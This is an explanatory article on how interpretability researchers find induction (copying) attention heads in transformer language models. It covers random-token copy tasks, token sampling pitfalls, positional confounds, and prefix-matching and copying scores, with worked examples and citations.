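# Finding the attention heads that copy: activation patching with random-token copy tasks

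## Attention heads and how a transformer copies from its prompt

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some of them copy: when a string appears a second time in a prompt, they raise the score of whatever followed it the first time, which lets the model repeat a passage it has seen only once. Researchers look for these heads by giving a model repeated sequences of random tokens and moving internal activations between a run where copying is possible and one where it is not. They want to know which heads do the copying and what they can conclude about a head found this way.

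This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Copying was one of the first language model behaviours that researchers traced to particular components.

### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Tokens do not always match words. "Ralph" with a space in front of it may be a single token, while the same name at the start of a paragraph, with no space, splits into "R" and "alph". At every position, the model scores each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position.

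The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and this vector starts the residual stream at that position. A series of layers follows. A standard layer holds a set of attention heads and an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each component takes the residual stream as input and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a plain sum:

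$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers up to layer $\ell$. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes the real sum slightly more complicated. Each component's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, but a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so many heads can use the same stream without interfering with one another.

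After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities that add up to one. Because the final vector is a sum that includes a term from each head, a researcher can calculate how much one head's term raised or lowered a given token's logit.

A model with no attention could still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But it could use only the current token to predict the next one, and copying from the prompt requires information about earlier tokens.

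### The two halves of an attention head

At each position a head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and it compares this query with a key vector from every position up to and including the current one. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. To say that a head "attends to" a position means only that the position gets a large weight. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, passes it through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, and leaving aside a constant scaling factor, the whole operation is:

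$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues made use of the fact that the four weight matrices appear only in pairs. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes once it attends there. To show that this split is real, they suggest a thought experiment in which we run an attention-only model, record every attention weight, then run the model again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the remaining computation is on the OV side.

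To copy from the prompt, a head needs a QK circuit that attends to the right token and an OV circuit that copies it. A head can attend to the right token but write nothing useful, or have an OV circuit that copies perfectly but a QK circuit that attends to the wrong token.

Models with a single attention layer can already copy crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads had OV circuits that mostly raised the logit of whatever token the head attended to. Their QK circuits attended to earlier tokens that, based on word statistics from training, could plausibly come next. This mechanism produces some odd errors. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because its QK circuit relates "keep" to "in", its OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind", and no part of the head combines all three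 words.

### The two-head circuit

Copying a sequence properly requires a stricter rule, which Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For each token, the correct output is the token that came right after its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. In the pattern A B … A, the correct output at the second A is B.

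Two heads in different layers can carry this out.

1. At B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back, to A. It writes information about A into the residual stream at B. That position now holds the identity of B and also a mark that amounts to "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the marks that the previous-token head left behind, so the key at B encodes A. Query and key match, and most of the attention goes to B.
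3. The induction head's OV circuit takes the identity of B from that position and writes a vector at the second A that raises B's logit.

In step 2, the induction head attends to the token after the earlier A, not to the earlier A itself, because the previous-token head has in effect shifted every key forward by one place. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, meaning that the output of one head goes into the keys of another. When the current token has not occurred before, no key matches. In their models, the induction head then attended to a special token at the start of the text and wrote almost nothing.

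None of the three steps depends on what A and B are. The circuit doesn't need stored information about which words tend to follow which, so it works as well on gibberish as on a surname.

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published this account in December 2021. They had trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. This drastic simplification let them multiply out the weights and interpret the results. They measured how strongly each second-layer head drew on the output of each first-layer head. One first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, stood out. They named the second-layer heads that drew on it induction heads.

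They then tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which they thought was probably the hardest test available because ordinary word statistics don't help with it. The heads still attended to the right tokens. The weights also supported this interpretation. If a QK circuit matches a token with itself and an OV circuit makes a token raise its own logit, both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads were extreme on both measures. One of the paper's diagrams later turned out to have a bug. The corrected version kept the link to the previous-token head and added some others, an early hint that real circuits are more complicated than the three steps above. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, which made it possible to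 look for them in models too large to read weight by weight.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, a head's attention score for a pair of positions depends only on the two tokens and their positions. The residual stream at B has no information about the preceding token, so the score between the second A and B cannot depend on whether an A came before B. A first-layer head can attend to the earlier A, but it can retrieve only A from there, not the B that follows. Two heads in the same layer cannot solve this by having one find the earlier A and the other attend to the token after it, because heads in a layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's results.

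Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by building the missing piece into the architecture. They made each key a mixture of the key at its own position and the key one position back, in a proportion learned in training. Ordinary one-layer models did not develop the marked improvement in prediction over a long context that deeper models show, but one-layer models with the altered keys did. This fits the explanation well, although the researchers measured prediction over a whole context and not the copying of a particular token.

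There is also a proof, and it makes the claim more precise. Sanford and colleagues define the size of a one-layer transformer as the number of heads $h$ times the embedding dimension $m$ times the bits of numerical precision $p$, and they show that a model that solves the task on inputs of length $n$ must satisfy

$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

meaning that its size has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and a precision that grows with the logarithm of $n$, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the input is long.

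The argument uses a row of $k$ slots, each followed by an arbitrary bit. One slot holds a question mark, the others hold zeros, and the row ends in another question mark. The correct final output is the bit that follows the first question mark. Suppose Alice has the bits and Bob has the slots. In a single attention layer, each head's final output is a weighted average that splits into a part that depends on Alice's bits and a part that depends on Bob's slots. Alice could therefore send Bob a summary of her part, using roughly $mp$ bits per head, and Bob could work out the answer. But Alice does not know which of her $k$ bits Bob needs, so her summaries for all the heads must total at least $k$ bits.

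"One layer cannot copy" is therefore shorthand. A one-layer model large enough for its input might be able to copy, but it would have to grow as prompts got longer, while a small two-layer model would not need to grow.

### Why researchers start with copying

In a copying task, the right answer at every position is known by definition, and a few lines of code can generate as many new cases as an experiment needs. Most other things people want to find inside a language model have no such definite answers. For example, it is hard to say what output proves that a model has registered sarcasm, and harder to write ten thousand test cases that everyone would agree on.

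Random tokens also help show whether a model is copying from its prompt or recalling an association from training. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) gives the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", which a model would naturally continue with "Susie". The model could be copying the name from the prompt or using an association between "Granny" and "Susie" that it learned in training, and the output would look the same. Random tokens have no such associations. When a random sequence appears twice, the first occurrence is unpredictable and the second repeats it exactly, so a model that predicts the second well must be using its prompt.

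Several components may produce the answer to a copy task, even when that answer is known in advance. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it gives on average more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that should come next. It found 13 to 15 such heads in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, on sequences 128 tokens long, so anyone looking for copying heads in a model of that size should expect to find many.

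### Observing, ablating and patching

Researchers study a head in three basic ways. They observe it by running the model as usual and recording where the head attends or what it outputs. They ablate it by replacing its output with zero, its average or a value from another input, and measuring how much worse the model does. They patch it by taking its output from one run, inserting it into a run on a different prompt, and measuring how the model's output changes. Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues also count replacement by zero or an average as activation patching.

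The choice of method matters because the methods can disagree about the same heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) observed four models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families on repeated random blocks and picked out the five heads in each that attended most strongly to the right token. Every model still copied after all five heads were ablated at once. The ablation removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the models' gain from the repetition.

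The paper interprets the small loss after ablating the five heads in GPT-2-large as a sign that other heads compensated for the missing ones. If so, the five may well have been doing the copying before the ablation. Attention patterns alone could not have shown how little the model's performance depended on these heads, and the ablation doesn't show how much they contribute when the model is intact. Patching instead tests whether one head's output, placed in a run where the prompt offers nothing to copy, is enough by itself to make the missing token more likely.

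## Building a copy task from random tokens

A random-token copy task gives the model a sequence of randomly chosen tokens written out twice, and it takes a few lines of code to build. The choice of tokens, their number, and their spacing affect which heads do well on it. In the most common version, a head can get a perfect attention score without comparing any tokens.

### What randomness removes and what it leaves

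Putting tokens in random order prevents a model from relying on the memorised phrases, grammar and word associations that help it in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues particularly wanted to rule out the crude copying heads found in one-layer models. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) similarly uses random tokens to avoid confounds from normal token statistics.

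This works only on average, because a single random draw can still put "blue" just before "sky". In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) shuffled 500 common English words, each a single token, repeated one of them at the end, and recorded the probability the model gave each word in the list as the next token. Averaged over 5,000 shuffles, the word associations mostly cancelled out, and the probabilities were nearly flat except at a few positions, such as the one right after the repeated word's first occurrence.

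A copy task built from random tokens still has some regularities. The second copy repeats the first exactly, so when the current token matches an earlier one, the tokens before them match too, and the task cannot distinguish a head that compares one token from a head that compares several. The distance between the copies is also the same at every position. Tokens still differ in frequency, so a model may give a common token a higher probability than a rare one before any copying happens.

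### Choosing the tokens

The simplest method is to draw uniformly from the whole vocabulary, but this can pick tokens the model has hardly ever seen. Developers build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and often on different data. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's gets its own token but very little training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these tokens under-trained. The paper's title comes from the token "SolidGoldMagikarp", which they confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two models that reuse GPT-2's tokenizer.

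An under-trained token can break copying at the input or the output. In models with separate input and output matrices, its input embedding may stay close to zero, which leaves a head very little to match. At the output, training makes the logits very negative for tokens that are never the right answer. Land and Bartolo used a kind of copy test to check for these tokens. They wrote repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely, and confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all of them.

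They ran this test on the 2% of each vocabulary that looked most suspicious based on the weights. The first three columns below give their counts, and the last two are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary | Chance of at least one in 25 uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 49 | 0.10% | 2% |
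| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% | 27% |

Uniform sampling is therefore fairly safe for Pythia and quite risky for Gemma 2B. These figures are also somewhat too low, because Land and Bartolo left out two kinds of token that they could not easily test. The first kind holds only part of a character's bytes. The second is unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces it from text. A researcher should exclude both, along with special tokens such as the marker for the start of a text. To find the unreachable tokens, a researcher can decode each token to text, tokenize that text again and check which tokens don't come back.

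*Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial notebook for the open-source interpretability library Penzai, reports that Gemma "tends to get confused" by token IDs picked uniformly at random, and uses random digits instead. It attributes the confusion to the unnatural mix of tokens. Under-trained tokens are probably not the whole explanation, since by the count above more than nine in ten 25-token sequences would contain none. The notebook is explicitly exploratory and gives no measurements for uniform sampling, so its observation is more a practical warning than a finding.

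A second method is to sample from a middle band of the vocabulary. Olsson and colleagues excluded the most and least common tokens. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, sampled tokens whose IDs (their numbers in the vocabulary) fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles, to avoid special and rare tokens. But an ID is only a rough guide to frequency. Tokenizers usually build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs, so strings that were common in the tokenizer's data tend to get low IDs. A token can have a mid-range ID and still be almost absent from the model's training data. Counts from that data would be a better guide, but developers rarely publish them.

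Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) use a third method in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* to avoid under-trained tokens. They pick a random document from the Pile, a large public text collection, tokenize it and shuffle the tokens. Every token then comes from real text, and common tokens appear about as often as they normally do. The method has two drawbacks. Tokens from a single document share a subject, so some of the associations that the shuffle was meant to break can return by chance. Common tokens such as commas also tend to appear several times in the same sequence.

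Repeated tokens make a copy task ambiguous. If a comma comes before "oak" in one place and before "verb" in another, matching the comma doesn't determine which word a head should copy. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) argues that, in general, matching the content of tokens that repeat within a string need not identify the right occurrence. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) treats copying a string with no repeated tokens as a separate task, one that an induction circuit naturally solves.

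Uniform sampling also produces duplicates, but mainly in long sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a sequence of 25 tokens has less than a 1% chance of containing any, while a sequence of 1,000 will contain about ten matching pairs. Penzai's digits are the extreme case, because a string of 20 digits has to repeat some. In its example, "01" is followed by 9 in one place and 4 in another, so a head that matches only one or two digits can't reliably find the right place to copy from.

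A test made up entirely of digits could also miss heads that copy words or favour heads that copy numbers, since Olsson and colleagues note that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of token. For a model with a large vocabulary, shuffling a real document and removing the duplicates looks like the safest of these options. For Pythia, uniform sampling without replacement is simpler and probably good enough.

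### Length, repeats and markers

Researchers use random sequences of very different lengths. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times, while Bajaj and colleagues repeated 1,000 tokens twice to score heads. Longer sequences give more positions to average over, but some heads may be unable to attend far enough back to see the first copy. In the larger models that Olsson and colleagues studied, some heads could attend only within a fixed window of recent positions, so they would fail on a sequence longer than that window, however well they matched tokens.

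Two copies are enough to test copying. More copies give more data, but they also give a head several correct places to attend. By the fourth copy, each token has already appeared three times, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens that followed those appearances will score low if the score counts only the latest one.

Most researchers should also begin the sequence with the model's usual start token, so that induction heads have a token to attend to when they find no match. Olsson and colleagues included a start token when testing where heads attend but mistakenly left it out when testing what heads write. They report that without it, some heads that did match prefixes in real text got anomalously low scores.

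A separator between the copies is optional. Feucht and colleagues use a newline, and Sabry and Belz use a single space. The separator marks where the repeat begins and increases the distance between the copies by one. It doesn't make the first token of the second copy predictable, because the separator has not appeared earlier, so there is no previous successor to copy.

### A head that only counts positions

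Take five random tokens, "lamp seven grid oak verb", at positions 1 to 5, and repeat them at positions 6 to 10. At position 8 the current token is "grid". It last appeared at position 3, so the induction target is position 4, which holds "oak". The other positions work in the same way:

| Current position | Current token | Earlier occurrence | Induction target | Distance back to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
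| 6 | lamp | 1 | 2 (seven) | 4 |
| 7 | seven | 2 | 3 (grid) | 4 |
| 8 | grid | 3 | 4 (oak) | 4 |
| 9 | oak | 4 | 5 (verb) | 4 |

The target is always four places back, so a head that attended there regardless of the tokens would get a perfect attention score on this prompt without matching any tokens. If it also copied the token there, it would predict every one of these tokens correctly.

Longer sequences have the same problem. With $N$ tokens in each copy and $g$ tokens between the copies, the target is always $N + g - 1$ places back. The induction score that Bajaj and colleagues use averages a head's attention at exactly this distance, with $N = 1{,}000$ and $g = 0$:

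$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $k$ indexes the tokens of the second copy. The formula does not show why the attention went there.

This confound is a bigger concern for the five-token version than for the thousand-token version. Some heads do attend at a short fixed distance. Previous-token heads are one example, and Penzai's notebook shows a head in an early layer of Gemma that appears to attend two tokens back. A head that attends exactly 999 tokens back seems much less likely, since attending at that distance would rarely help predict ordinary text. The confound is easy to remove from both versions.

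One way is to vary the gap. With three random filler tokens at positions 6 to 8, the second copy starts at position 9. "Grid" now comes back at position 11, and its target is still position 4, seven places back. The head that counts four back attends to position 7, a filler token, and scores zero. A head that counts seven back would still pass, so the gap needs to vary across prompts. If it varies evenly from 0 to 9 tokens, any fixed distance is right in only a tenth of the prompts, while a head that matches tokens should do about equally well at every gap. Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, trained small models on a version of the task with random distances. Standard attention reached 0.99 accuracy within 500 steps, so the random distances did not make the task too hard to learn.

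Varying the length of the sequence has the same effect. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) notes that the distance to the token to copy depends on the string's length. It proves that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on relative distance can copy every string of zeros and ones up to length 5.

Another way is to keep the total length fixed and permute the filler in the first half. In the running example, "grid oak" stays together and is shuffled among the other three tokens. One result is "grid oak lamp verb seven", with the second half unchanged. The target for "grid" at position 8 is now position 2, while the counting head still attends to position 4. The pair can start at position 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance, so counting four back is right a quarter of the time. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses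 a similar design with a single pair. It places one A in the first half of a random 128-token sequence, with B directly after it, and another A somewhere in the second half.

*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) tests the two explanations directly against each other. It compares how much a head attends to a token that has the right prefix but the wrong position and to one that has the right position but the wrong prefix. A head that matches content should attend more to the first, and a head that counts positions should attend more to the second.

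### Arrangements that test other things

Exact repetition gives every token a single correct successor. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) instead gave one anchor token several successors. They built each prompt by repeating a random anchor A, with a new run of random tokens after each occurrence except the last, which ended the prompt. They sampled each run without replacement and excluded A. They then measured the probability the model gave to each token that had immediately followed an earlier A.

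There is no single right answer, so the design tests which earlier occurrence the model favours. Averaging over about 5,000 prompts evened out token frequency across positions, so any token was as likely to follow the first A as the last. All seven models tested favoured tokens that had followed an A, but they differed in which ones. Mistral tended to favour the later occurrences and Falcon-Mamba the earlier ones. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state and has no attention heads, so copying behaviour alone doesn't prove that attention heads are doing the copying.

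A second experiment in the same paper tests whether a model can match more than one token. The prompt contains five short episodes, each with a unique context token, the shared anchor A and a unique target, in that order. Between episodes there are 200 random tokens. The prompt ends with one of the context tokens followed by A, so a model that matches only A has five candidate targets and must also match the context token to identify the correct one. The four transformers gave the correct target the highest probability in most cases, though the other four targets often had smaller peaks.

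Single heads can show this kind of matching too. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a rule that attends to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. Adding two-token matches to the rule recovered another 10%. A plain repeated sequence would not have distinguished one-token from two-token matching.

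Sabry and Belz test the direction of copying by pairing a forward task, in which "A B C D E" is repeated in the same order, with a backward one, in which it is repeated as "E D C B A". In the running example without a separator, a reversed second half would put the correct tokens 2, 4, 6 and 8 places back, so no fixed distance works. The standard induction circuit also fails, because it finds its target through a mark there that identifies the preceding token. In backward copying, the target is the token before the earlier match. The model had not yet read the matching token at that position, so it could not have left a mark identifying it there. A different circuit could attend to the earlier match itself and copy the previous-token mark stored there.

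Sabry and Belz added short copy sequences, both forward and backward, to the training data of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Even in models trained on backward copies, the scores for backward-copying heads stayed near zero. A high forward score is therefore weak evidence that a model can retrieve its context in other orders.

### Checking that the model copies

Before looking at any head, a researcher should measure how well the model predicts each copy of the sequence. Accuracy should be close to chance on the first copy and much better on the second. If it is well above chance on the first, the tokens are more predictable than intended. If it is poor on the second, the model isn't doing the task, and a head with a high attention score may have no effect on the output. Patching also needs a clear difference between the run where copying is possible and the run where it isn't.

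Penzai's notebook runs this check first. In the first copy, Gemma 7B gave the correct digit a probability of about 5–10%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. After the first four digits of the second copy, the probability rose to about 80–100%. It makes sense to report results by position, since the first few tokens of the second copy may be much harder than the rest and can lower the average.

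Even large, capable models need this check. Bajaj and colleagues ran a shuffled-word test in *Temporal Dependencies* on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results differed widely. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word. The base version of Mistral favoured repeating the current word, and Llama showed only a slight preference for the correct successor.

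The results also depended on the task. When the same researchers asked models to reproduce lists of 14 letters after seeing examples, Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably. The researchers therefore ran that experiment only on Qwen and Llama, even though Llama had barely responded to a single repeated word. Because success on one kind of copying doesn't guarantee success on another, the accuracy check has to use the same prompts as the experiment on the heads.

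## Scoring heads by where they attend and what they write

Most searches for copying heads begin by running the model on repeated random tokens, recording where each head attends and what it writes, and ranking the heads. A few ordinary runs are enough to score every head, whereas ablation and patching need a separate run for each one. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head in turn grows as roughly the 1.33 power of the parameter count, because larger models have more heads and each run also takes more compute. They scored heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters but ablated them only in small ones.

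### What a head does and how it does it

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties it shows on a repeated random sequence. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Real heads have these properties to varying degrees, but the researchers found a clear group that scored far above chance on both.

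This behavioural definition describes what a head does on one kind of input, while the two-head circuit from the earlier work on small models describes how a head could do it. Although both go by the name "induction head", a high-scoring head in a large model may not rely on a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that loosely matched several preceding tokens, which requires information from more than one position back. Even a head that always attends a fixed number of positions back would satisfy the definition on a prompt where the distance to the target never changes.

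Olsson and colleagues compared the scores with the weights in small attention-only models and found good agreement. Heads with high copying scores tended to have OV circuits with mostly positive eigenvalues. Heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to have QK circuits that matched a token with itself when the key came through a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report this agreement only for small models, so a high score in a large model is evidence of the behaviour but does not show which mechanism produces it.

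### The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score is the induction score that Bajaj and colleagues use: for a sequence of $N$ tokens repeated once, the average attention from each position $i$ in the second copy to position $i - N + 1$. For "lamp seven grid oak verb" written twice, $N$ is 5 and the score is the average of four attention weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{6,2} + a_{7,3} + a_{8,4} + a_{9,5}}{4}$$

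If a head gives these targets weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, its score is 0.775. The sum leaves out position 10 because the prompt ends there, with no next token to copy.

A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.14 on this prompt. That is quite high for a head that does no matching, so it's a good reason to use longer sequences. With 1,000 tokens in each copy, the same head would score less than 0.001.

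The wording of the score in Olsson and colleagues' appendix could mislead anyone implementing it. It describes attention to the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats". For the second "grid", this would be "seven", but the induction target is "oak". Elsewhere the paper makes clear that the head should attend to the token that induction predicts next.

An average can also hide differences between positions. A score of 0.5 could come from a head that gives every target half of its attention, or from one that gives half of the targets all of its attention and the rest none. The second case is quite possible if some heads specialise in certain kinds of token, so it's worth checking the individual attention weights before dismissing a head with a middling score.

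### Attention that rests on the start token

Heads often attend to the start token when there is no match, and that token can have a very short value vector. A large attention weight on it may therefore contribute little to the head's output, while a much smaller weight on another token contributes most of it.

Feucht and colleagues correct for this with value-weighted attention. They multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescale the results to add up to one:

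$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}$$

Suppose that we add a start token to the five-token prompt, and that a head at the second "grid" has the following invented values:

| Attended token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product | Value-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| "oak" (the target) | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
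| All others | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

By its raw attention, this head looks like a weak match for "oak". After the correction, "oak" accounts for most of what it retrieves.

Feucht and colleagues use these corrected weights to compute their next-token matching score. They insert a short run of random tokens after the first copy of a random sequence and end the prompt just before that run would repeat. The score is the attention from the last position to the first token of the run, averaged over many prompts.

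The correction rescales the attention weights, which hides how much the head writes in total. Suppose a head gives 0.99 of its attention to a start token with a value vector of length 0.01, and 0.01 to "oak" with a value vector of length 2. Its value-weighted attention to "oak" is 0.67, although it writes very little. Reporting both the raw and the corrected attention would make such cases easier to spot. The length of a value vector also doesn't show which token's logit the head will raise.

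### Two ways to score copying

Olsson and colleagues score copying with a ratio of logits. They generate 25 random tokens and multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix, the final matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. This gives how much the head directly raises or lowers each token's logit. They subtract the mean and set negative values to zero, so only increases count. Then they compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sample.

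For example, if a head attends to "oak" and raises the logit of "oak" by 3, that of "lamp" by 1, and no others, "oak" receives three quarters of the total increase. The researchers rescale this ratio to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended token. The score does not depend on whether the head attended to the right place, so a head that always copies the current token could get a perfect score and be useless for induction.

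The second method is direct logit attribution, which measures a head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token. Let $u_t$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. Leaving aside the final layer normalisation, the contribution of a head at position $i$ is

$$c_i(t) = u_t^\top \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The sum is simply the head's output from the earlier equation. A raw contribution is hard to compare across heads, because some write much longer vectors than others. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, solve this by comparing the correct token with 512 random tokens that do not appear in the prompt:

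$$z_i(t) = \frac{c_i(t) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's contributions to the 512 unrelated tokens. If a head adds 0.8 to the logit of "oak" and an average of 0.1 to the unrelated tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $z$ is 3.5. Doubling the length of the head's output doubles all three numbers and leaves $z$ unchanged. The drawback, as with value-weighted attention, is that a head writing a tiny vector in the right direction can score as well as one that strongly affects the logits.

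The choice of comparison tokens also affects the score. A head that attends to the whole prompt and slightly raises the logit of every token in it would score well if the comparison tokens came from outside the prompt, even though it doesn't distinguish "oak" from "verb". Olsson and colleagues' ratio would be lower for this head, because the ratio's comparison tokens come from the same sample. The second method relies on the prefix-matching score to exclude such heads.

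This is one reason to require both scores. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) combines them differently, multiplying the prefix-matching score by a copying score based on direct logit attribution. The product is convenient for ranking because a head that scores zero on either measure gets zero overall. But a moderate product could come from two moderate scores or from one high and one low score, so it's better to publish both scores as well.

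### Where to set the threshold

No natural boundary separates induction heads from other heads, so researchers have to choose one. *Copy-Paste Language Models* uses a fixed threshold of 0.3 on the attention score alone. The researchers also trained models with an extra output component that can point directly to an earlier token and copy it. These models had 4 heads above the threshold, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models, yet they copied better. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies.

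Prompt length also matters. The ordinary models got worse at copying as the distance between the copies grew. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, the one using full attention predicted the second copy worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. A count at one length may not hold at another, so researchers should report the length along with the threshold.

Chen and colleagues used a relative threshold instead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they counted a head as an induction head if it exceeded the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying, and 7 of the 1,024 heads qualified. By construction, about 51 heads exceed the 95th percentile on each score. If the scores were unrelated, we would expect two or three heads to pass both thresholds by chance. Seven is more than that, but a percentile threshold can label some heads as induction heads even in a model that has none, so the raw scores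 are still necessary.

Fixed thresholds are also unreliable when scores come from different implementations. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.54 for the base version of Mistral (standard deviation 0.06) and say that most heads score similarly. With a threshold of 0.3, nearly every head in that model would count as an induction head. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results for a model of similar size, or with the near-zero score that the formula gives a head with evenly spread attention. A difference in how the researchers computed or scaled the scores seems more likely than a model made almost entirely of induction heads.

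For most purposes, it's probably best to rank the heads, plot the distribution of their scores and check whether any clearly stand out. Researchers who need a cutoff can choose one for that model and prompt length, and test whether their conclusions change when they move it.

### Early surveys of open models

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. He found potential induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. He also tested one head in GPT-2 XL and one in GPT-Neo-2.7B by repeating the first paragraph of a long Harry Potter prompt. In both heads, nearly every token in the repetition attended to the token after its earlier occurrence.

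Nanda's undated web page *Induction Mosaic* extended the search to about 40 open models. He gave each model repeated random tokens and measured each head's average attention to the token after the previous copy of the current one. The page has one heatmap per model, with a cell for each head, layers running from left to right and head numbers on the vertical axis. The heatmaps show roughly how many heads score high and at what depth. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so a cell's vertical position has no meaning.

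The mosaic shows how widely the attention pattern occurs, but it contains no copying scores. It also doesn't show where the heads will be in a new model. Induction heads formed in the last layer of Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, but in their models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed before the halfway point.

### Why a high score is only a correlation

Both scores are computed from a normal run of the model, and neither shows how the output would change without the head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims*, Huang (2026) ranks claims about heads from lowest to highest: correlation, decodability (whether information can be read out of a component), an effect under intervention, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. The prefix-matching score is at the lowest level, correlation. Direct logit attribution is a little more informative,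 since the head's term is part of the sum that forms the logit, but it involves no intervention either.

A head can attend to the right token and still fail to copy it. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and left their purpose an open question. If we screened heads by attention alone, we would label these as induction heads.

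*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides different evidence that scoring heads by attention alone misses information in what they write. It describes a method for tracing which training examples promote a given head. When the researchers replaced their measure of the whole induction head with one based only on prefix matching, the method got worse at finding examples that promoted induction.

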